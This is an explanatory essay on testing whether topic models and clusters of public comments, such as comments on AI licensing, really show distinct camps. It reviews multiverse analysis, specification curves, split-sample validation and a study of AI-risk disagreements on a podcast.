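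DiMaggio, Nag and Blei (2013), in *Exploiting affinities between topic modeling and the sociological perspective on culture*, compare a topic model to a lens. The best number of topics depends on what the researcher wants to see, just as the right lens depends on whether someone is reading or looking at distant objects. They conclude that no statistical test can identify that number when the aim is interpretation. *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities* extends the comparison to a "statistical lens" into which scholars build their own knowledge and assumptions.

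DiMaggio and colleagues used a 12-topic LDA model to study 7,958 newspaper articles that mentioned US government funding for the arts. Three topics concerned conflict: one covered controversial grants, one fights in Congress, and one arts funding as part of a wider culture war. These topics accounted for 7 to 9 per cent of each year's words from 1986 to 1988, and 33 per cent in 1989.

Before relying on such figures, the researchers tested their interpretations against events. They had interpreted the first topic as being about controversial grants, so they expected it to grow after April 1989, when a dispute broke out over a photograph of a crucifix in urine. It grew by about 5,900 words a month. The topic about Congress also grew as they predicted after Republicans won control in 1994. The researchers argue that once an interpretation has passed tests like these, the amount of text on a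 topic can serve as evidence about the world.

This goes further than the comparison with a lens suggests, and it is mostly reasonable. The events did not come from the model, so they are independent evidence of what the topics are about. But they do not show that there are exactly three kinds of conflict, since a model with four conflict topics might have passed the same tests.

They also checked whether the model could separate different uses of the word "museum", for example in articles about new buildings and in reviews of exhibitions. Where a topic made up at least 35 per cent of an article, the model put 62 of 66 classifiable uses in the expected topic. Below that level it could not reliably tell the uses apart, and it assigned about half of the words in the corpus to topics below that level.

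DiMaggio and colleagues call the three conflict topics frames, or ways of presenting an issue. The topics don't represent three camps, because a single article could contain all three. The *Wall Street Journal* used the culture-war frame more than the other papers did, but it also reported on Congress and controversial grants.

### Shadrova's objection

Shadrova (2021), in *Topic models do not model topics*, argues that the method has a more basic problem, because linguists have no agreed definition of a topic for a model to find. For the sentence "The King died and then the Queen died," a linguist might give the topic as the King and then the Queen, a literary scholar as grief, and a social scientist as royalty. No word in the sentence refers to grief. Readers infer it from what they know about the world, so a program that counts which words occur together cannot extract it.

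Words that occur together may also belong to different subjects. Shadrova imagines a topic whose word list includes "news", "journalist", "TV" and, further down, "cat". An analyst would name the topic "media", but the model's estimate of how much of the corpus the topic covers would include some passages about cat food. This is a good reason not to treat topic sizes as exact measurements. *Words Alone* adds that a chart of one topic over time can hide large changes in the words that the topic stands for.

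Shadrova cites a comparison by Gillings and Hardie in which some people named 20 topics from word lists and others named them after reading the documents closely. Only one name matched. Some differences were small, such as "wildlife" against "endangered or extinct wildlife", but one topic was named "community" from its word list when its documents were about terrorism.

Shadrova also makes a less convincing argument about the number of possible models. An analyst who considers five values of K and 10,000 starting points faces 50,000 possible models, so checking 50 by hand leaves 99.9 per cent unexamined. But if those 50 are chosen at random and a group appears in all of them, it very probably appears in at least 94 per cent of the rest. Sampling can therefore show how stable a group is, but not that the group means what its name suggests, which is Shadrova's main concern.

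Shadrova also objects to how researchers use the word "exploratory". They publish a topic model as a first look at the data, nobody follows it up, and later readers treat it as an established result.

### "This debate has three camps"

Suppose an analyst maps the 5,000 comments on AI licences and gets three clear groups, about costs to start-ups, outside oversight and open models. The sentence "this debate has three camps" could then stand for quite different claims:

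| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Sorting the comments this way drew attention to a group worth studying | People who read the comments find the group informative |
| Most comments are about costs, oversight or open models | Readers count the subjects in a random sample |
| The commenters form three camps | People's positions on several questions fall into three separate groups |

Grimmer and King's defence of many maps fully covers the first claim. Another map with different groups does not refute it and may draw attention to something else. The second claim is a modest measurement, which an analyst could test much as Grimmer and King measured taunting. An official who hears "three camps" will take that to mean the third claim, but the map is only a reason to investigate that claim.

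Evidence for the third claim has to come from outside the map and needs careful interpretation. Suppose readers who have not seen the map record whether each of 500 commenters wants each of three measures: licences, strict liability for developers, and limits on the release of model weights. The yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. If all eight combinations were equally common, any three would cover about 38 per cent of commenters. If three combinations that the analyst named in advance cover 80 per cent, that looks like strong evidence of three camps.

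Three sets of answers can cover 75 per cent of people even when there are no camps. Suppose people differ only in how much regulation they will accept, and everyone regards licences as the mildest measure, liability as stricter, and limits on weights as the strictest. Then only four sets of answers occur: none of the measures, licences alone, licences with liability, and all three. If people are spread evenly over these four, any three cover 75 per cent. Many comments will also mention only one or two of the measures, in which case the analyst has to ask the commenters directly.

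The two sides of the dispute disagree less on this claim than they appear to. Grimmer and King measured their new category with fresh coding, and DiMaggio and colleagues looked for outside events before treating topic sizes as evidence. Shadrova accepts a study of German court decisions in which the researchers used a topic model only to find relevant words, then built the categories from their knowledge of law. The 2025 review recommends treating a model's output as a source of hypotheses to test by another method, and cites Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart (2022) for the view that topic modelling is not ideal for measurement.

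DiMaggio and colleagues still disagree with Shadrova about how much a topic model can prove after it has passed an outside test. They would accept a rise in a topic's share of the text as evidence that the debate changed, while Shadrova would want to know how many of the counted words were about that subject. For a large change, such as the jump from at most 9 per cent to 33 per cent in the arts coverage, a few words about other subjects hardly matter. But they could determine whether an official finds that 30 or 35 per cent of commenters belong to a camp.

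## Checks to run before a map informs AI policy

An analyst who has mapped the 5,000 comments on AI licences should try to disprove the claim that they contain three camps before reporting it to an official. The table lists eight checks in the order to run them. The order matters because an analyst who has already seen a pleasing map will find it hard to write an impartial list of settings.

| Check | Failure it detects | Result that counts against the map |
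|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and the defensible specifications | Fitting the claim or the settings to the result | The final claim differs from the written one, or needs settings that were not on the list |
| 2. Run the pipeline on similar data without groups | Cutting a continuum into camps | The artificial data score as well as the comments do |
| 3. Run every listed specification | Dependence on arbitrary settings | The groups appear only under a few settings that are no better than the rest |
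| 4. Count how often pairs of comments land together | Unstable membership | Members land together no more often than neighbours in data without groups |
| 5. Discover the groups on half the comments and test them on the other half | Accidents of one sample | Differences between the groups disappear in the second half |
| 6. Have readers code positions without seeing the labels | Subjects mistaken for sides | Positions are as mixed inside the groups as in the whole corpus |
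| 7. Vary the label prompts and models | Names that add a position or an identity | The names switch between a subject and a type of person |
| 8. Compare the groups with votes, coalitions or surveys | Errors shared by everything that relies on the texts | The groups do not predict who votes or acts together |

A map that only helps people find things to read needs far fewer checks. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) fitted LDA with 80 topics to 224,123 abstracts about openness of every kind, from open-source software to open surgery. They used the topics to find 98 concepts of openness, then collected definitions of each concept and analysed them by hand. The choice of 80 topics affects their conclusions only if it made them miss an important concept, which a few runs with other numbers of topics could check.

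### Writing down the claim and testing it on data without groups

The written claim should name the people it covers, the number of groups and what the members of each group share. "Most of these commenters belong to one of three groups, and members of each group mostly give the same answers on licences, liability and model weights" could be shown to be wrong in several ways, whereas "The AI debate has three camps" is too vague to test. The analyst then lists the defensible options for each choice, with a reason for each, and decides which results would disprove the claim. Someone outside the project should keep a dated copy of this plan.

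In the second check, the analyst runs the pipeline on two kinds of simulated data that contain no separate groups. One is a single bell-shaped cloud modelled on the real embeddings, and the other is a set of opinions spread evenly along a line. With 100 simulated datasets of each kind, a common rule is that the real comments should score higher than at least 95 of each kind. If running a few hundred specifications on every simulated dataset takes too long, a random selection of the specifications is usually enough.

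### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalyzing a study of whether women's religiosity and politics change with their menstrual cycle. That study found in its first sample, of 275 women, that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in committed relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

Steegen et al. identified five choices that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently, and took the alternatives from those researchers' other papers where possible. For example, the fertile days could run from day 7 to day 14 or from day 9 to day 17, and a woman who was dating one partner could count as single or as committed. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 120 versions of the dataset, and the effect was statistically significant in seven of them.

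In a second sample of 502 women, the same effect was significant in 88 of 210 versions, or 42 per cent. Steegen et al. looked at which choices made the difference rather than treating that figure as conclusive. One of the most important was how to classify women who were dating, and a clearer survey question would have removed that choice. An analyst making a map can do the same. If the camps appear only when the program splits comments into sentences, the analyst should work out which unit of text suits the claim before reporting anything.

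*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a related method that also tests all the results jointly. The curve shows the result of each specification in order of size and marks the choices behind it underneath. One example was a study reporting that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Five choices, such as which storms to leave out, gave 1,728 specifications. More feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 of them, but only 37 of the results were significant.

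Even 99 per cent agreement among specifications can arise by chance, because specifications that use the same data tend to agree with one another even when there is no effect to find. Simonsohn and colleagues tested this by shuffling the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and running every specification on each shuffled dataset. About 16 per cent of the shuffles produced agreement at least as lopsided as the original 99 per cent, and 425 of the 500 produced at least 37 significant results.

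The same test supported the result of a well-known experiment on job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names got significantly fewer callbacks in 85 of 90 specifications, far more than in the shuffled data (p < 0.002).

Pipal, Song and Boomgaarden (2022), in *If You Have Choices, Why Not Choose (and Share) All of Them?*, applied the approach to text analysis. They used 163,646 articles from 45 news sites in seven countries to test whether positive or negative news articles get more engagement on Facebook. Among other things, they varied the dictionary that scores words as positive or negative, the minimum article length, the text preparation and the statistical model. By coincidence, this also produced 1,728 specifications for each type of engagement.

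Articles that were more negative got more shares in every specification. For likes, the direction of the effect depended on the analyst's choices. One dictionary could produce a small preference for negative articles, and another could produce a sizeable preference for positive ones. An analyst who published only one analysis of likes could have reported either result and seen no sign of a problem.

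Pipal and colleagues also used topic models, to control for an article's subject, but did not vary the number of topics because a person has to interpret each new set. Mapmakers can avoid most of this work by comparing the membership of groups before naming them. To test whether an "oversight" group persists, a program can find the most similar group on every other map and calculate the Jaccard overlap. The specification curve then plots these overlaps from lowest to highest, next to a curve for data without groups. The comparison should use maps with the same K, because a finer map can lower the overlap just by splitting the group in two.

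### An invented example with 216 runs

Suppose an analyst runs k-means on every combination of four embedding models, three layouts, six values of K and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs. Submissions from two charities are in the same group in 200 of those runs, while submissions from a software company and an illustrator are in the same group in 97.

Two comments can land in the same group by chance, so the first figure, 93 per cent, does not mean the charities almost certainly belong to one faction, and the second, 45 per cent, does not amount to a coin toss. With K groups of equal size, the probability of a chance match is about 1/K, which is 50 per cent with two groups and 12.5 per cent with eight. Each value of K accounts for 36 of the runs.

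| K | Runs together by chance | The two charities | The company and the illustrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 34 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 26 |
| 4 | 9 | 35 | 17 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 34 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 31 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 56.7 | 200 | 97 |

The analyst can correct for chance in the same way as the adjusted Rand index does:

the charities: (200 − 56.7) / (216 − 56.7) = 0.90

the company and the illustrator: (97 − 56.7) / (216 − 56.7) = 0.25.

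The company and the illustrator therefore land in the same group more often than chance would predict, but only on maps with few groups. With six groups they match at the chance rate, and with eight they fall below it. The analyst may say that their submissions fall in the same broad part of the debate, but should not put them in the same narrow group. The charities stay together at every K, so the analyst may say that the pipeline treats their submissions as similar under nearly all the settings tried.

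Real groups are rarely equal in size, which raises the baseline. If the groups contain shares p₁ to p_K of the comments, the chance that two random comments land together is about

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

If one group held 70 per cent of the comments in every run, a random pair would land together at least 49 per cent of the time, or in about 106 runs. The company and the illustrator landed together in 97 runs, which would then be fewer than expected by chance. The analyst should therefore calculate the baseline from the actual group sizes in each run.

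Even if the charities land together in 200 of 216 runs, they may not belong to a faction. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so there are no factions, and every run cuts them into K equal parts. People at 0.01 and 0.12 land together in all 216 runs, because none of the six values of K puts a boundary between them. People at 0.49 and 0.51 land together in only 72, even though their opinions are closer, because every even K puts a boundary at 0.5.

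The analyst therefore also needs the counts from the simulated data in the second check. If a faction is real, its members should be grouped together more often, and with outsiders less often, than members of the groups that the pipeline finds in those simulations.

The runs are not independent evidence either, because all 216 use the same comments and only four embedding models. An ordinary significance test, which assumes independence, would put the rate at which the company and the illustrator are grouped together more than six standard errors above chance. They are also grouped together in 37 runs with four or more groups, and all 37 could have come from two of the embedding models. That would mean the result depends on how each model measures similarity, which the total doesn't show. 5,000 comments also make about 12.5 million pairs, and anyone who searches them for striking examples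 will find some, so the analyst should choose which pairs to examine before the first run.

### Testing the groups on comments that did not shape them

Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, recommend discovering categories on one part of a corpus and testing claims about them on the rest. They argue that no single rule for turning texts into categories (a "codebook function") is correct, because the best choice depends on the question. An analyst who uses the same texts to devise the categories and measure results can mistake noise for a finding. Reading the texts may not prevent this, because people easily find reasons for a pattern after they have seen it.

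They were mainly concerned with experiments, where the categories can even depend on who received which treatment. In their example, two people write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not, while two others write about polarisation if treated and immigration if not. If the first two are treated, the analyst sees only morals and immigration and creates two categories. If one person from each pair is treated, all four subjects appear. A discourse map usually involves no treatment, but its categories also depend on which comments the analyst happened to use, and the analyst runs the same risk of mistaking noise for a finding.

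Egami and colleagues randomly split the texts in half by default. The analyst can try any number of settings on the first half, then fixes the categories, labels, keywords and example documents, and looks at the second half only once. Decisions about text preparation must also be based only on the first half. A third party can hold the second half to make the separation credible.

On the licence map, the analyst would fix the whole pipeline using 2,500 comments, then assign each of the other 2,500 to the nearest existing group. The analyst might make 200 comparisons between groups in the first half, such as whether the oversight group contained more individuals, and find ten that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If there were no real differences, chance would produce ten such results on average, and an average of only 0.5 of those ten would be significant again in the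 second half.

Finding the same groups again in the second half of the data is weaker evidence than finding the same differences between them, because k-means divides points spread evenly along a line at almost the same place in any two large samples. All letters copied from one campaign template should go in the same half, since otherwise the second half partly repeats the first. Splitting also makes small groups harder to test, because a faction of 40 people leaves only about 20 for the test.

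### Readers, names and outside evidence

For the sixth check, readers take a random sample of comments from each group and record the position each comment takes. They should not know which group a comment came from, and "no position" must be one of the answers, because a forced choice would assign a side to comments that don't take one. Two readers should code each comment independently. If 70 per cent of 100 comments sampled from a group take a given position, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

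One check is how much knowing a person's group helps in guessing that person's answer. Suppose 60 per cent of commenters want licences. Guessing "yes" for everyone will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. If support in three equal groups is 80, 60 and 40 per cent, guessing each group's majority answer will still be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so knowing the group helps little. If support is instead 95, 80 and 5 per cent, the errors fall to 10 per cent. A claim about factions needs a large fall like this on several questions.

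To check the group names, the analyst can ask two language models from different developers to label each group by subject in one prompt and by shared position in another. The models should see randomly chosen comments as well as typical ones. Readers then judge whether the writer of each comment they review would accept the name. If a quarter of the people in "Supporters of regulation" would object to that name, it would be safer to name the group after its subject.

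The last check compares the map with something the organisations did outside the texts. Suppose the map puts 60 organisations in three groups of 20. Of the 1,770 pairs, 570, or 32 per cent, are in the same group. If 100 pairs have signed joint letters to the government and 34 of those pairs share a group, the map is hardly better than chance at predicting alliances. If 70 of them share a group, it predicts alliances well. The letters should cover several issues, since organisations can unite on one and disagree on the rest.

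A poor match is harder to interpret, because organisations sometimes sign letters with their usual opponents for tactical reasons, and most individuals never sign one. The analyst can send individual commenters a short survey instead, although those who reply may hold stronger views than those who don't.

Most of the pass marks in this procedure are conventions, including the 5 per cent level, the equal split and the quarter of writers who would reject a name. Steegen et al. deliberately set no threshold above which a result counts as robust. A group can be false even if it appears in 90 per cent of specifications, or real if it appears in only 40 per cent. It helps to fix the marks at the first check and publish the underlying numbers so that readers can apply stricter standards.

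### When the list of specifications misleads

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst still chooses which settings to include, and one who wants to keep the camps can leave out the settings that break them up. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can selectively add or omit options, and proposes collecting the options from many people. For a policy map, the analyst could invite a critic from each supposed camp to add settings before the first run. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no method can eliminate judgement, but argue that selective reporting is harder to hide in a family of analyses than in a single one. That seems right, provided readers can see the list of settings.

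Testing more combinations of analytic choices is not always better. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, consider an analysis with five choices, each between a better and a worse option. Only one of the 32 combinations, or 3 per cent, includes the better option every time. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4 per cent. The inferior combinations can hide a real effect and still make the analysis look exhaustive.

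Del Giudice and Gangestad give the example of a study on teenagers' well-being and digital technology, which included more than 15,000 measures of well-being, each built from a few questionnaire items. They put the reliability of one full 25-item questionnaire at about 0.80, where 1 would mean no noise, and that of a single item at about 0.14.

A real division could also look like an accident if most of the embedding models are bad at separating positions. Suppose only one of the four models in the 216 runs is good at it. The camps appear in 50 of that model's 54 runs but in only 10 of the other 162, for a total of 60 runs, or 28 per cent.

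Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore recommend deciding in advance which options are equivalent:

| Kind of choice | Example on a map | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equivalent | Random seed | Run them all and expect the same result |
| One option is better | Keeping the word "not" when the claim is about positions | Use the better option only |
| Nobody knows | 15 or 50 neighbours in UMAP | Run them all as an exploration, and report how the results differ |

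Embedding models are often in the last row, but the analyst can move them to the second row by testing them on pairs of comments whose positions people have coded. The decision to keep or drop a model has to rest on that test, since dropping one because its map shows no camps would defeat the purpose of the check.

Comparing runs cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If all four embedding models mainly capture subject matter, the 216 maps may agree closely on topics, and the analyst may mistake those topics for sides. Such agreement would show that the maps are stable, but not that they recover the actual sides in the debate.

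An easy safeguard is to test the map on comments whose positions are already known. Someone rewrites 100 comments so that each keeps most of its wording but takes the opposite position, and the analyst adds the rewrites to the corpus for a trial run. If most of them land in the same group as their originals, the map doesn't separate positions, even if it is stable. Like the coded positions and the outside evidence, these known answers are valuable because they don't depend on the embeddings.

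### Comparing reasons instead of clusters

An official deciding whether to commission research or start a negotiation may not need groups. Knowing what people disagree about is often more useful than knowing how many camps they form.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied the reasons that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for their views on AI risk. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and their premises from 493 episodes, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and produced the final version.

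The researchers then chose three debates and paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. The models judged whether the two conclusions were incompatible and, if so, where the reasoning behind them diverged. They also separated root disagreements from others that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. A map would probably put them in opposite camps. According to the comparison, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

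On existential risk, 40 per cent of root disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts and 11 per cent about values. On jobs, 48 per cent were about forecasts and 38 per cent about causes. Values accounted for about a third of disagreements in the debate about AI and human relationships, but that debate was small, and the share was not significantly higher than the share of values among the speakers' premises.

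The two sides also contradicted each other more often in some debates than in others. Their conclusions were incompatible in 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk, 37 per cent of those on jobs and 26 per cent of those on relationships. A map with one optimistic and one pessimistic camp for each debate would make all three look equally divided.

These results can help policymakers because each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. Better evidence can narrow a dispute about forecasts or causes, while a dispute about values may need negotiation. But Koçak and colleagues had the models classify conclusions as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic before comparing them, so the two sides come from the study's design and are not factions that the method discovered. The speakers are also guests chosen for one podcast, and the percentages are shares of argument pairs, not of people.

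The method also depends on researchers' choices. The models had to use the five types of premise, and for 76 per cent of conclusions they supplied at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Values were the type that speakers most often left unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted lines of reasoning. This is good evidence that the extraction works, but it does not test the later judgements about which disagreements are roots. Analysts need to check those judgements by varying the prompts and models, as they would for the labels on a map.

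### What to disclose, and what to check when time is short

A map that goes to policymakers should come with:

- the claim as the analyst first wrote it, and any later changes
- whose comments the map includes, how many the analyst removed and why
- the unit of analysis, embedding model, layout, clustering method and K, with a reason for each
- the number of specifications run and how often each named group appeared, next to the figures for data without groups
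- the number of comments that fit no group or changed groups often
- the share of sampled members who hold the position that the group's name suggests
- the prompts and models behind the names, and any names the analyst rejected
- the outside evidence, including any that did not match, and the checks nobody ran

An analyst with only a day can still write down the claim, then run the pipeline 12 times, covering every combination of two embedding models, two values of K and three seeds. Running it on one simulated dataset without groups will show whether it produces equally convincing camps when none exist. The analyst should also have a colleague read 20 random comments from each group with the names hidden. If a fifth of a group's members opposed its supposed position, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that the 20 comments included none of theirs.

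These quick checks can reveal a bad map, but they are too few to establish that a debate has camps. Until someone has coded positions on several questions and compared the groups with outside evidence, the official should be given a more modest claim, such as "The comments we read were mainly about costs to start-ups, outside oversight and open models."
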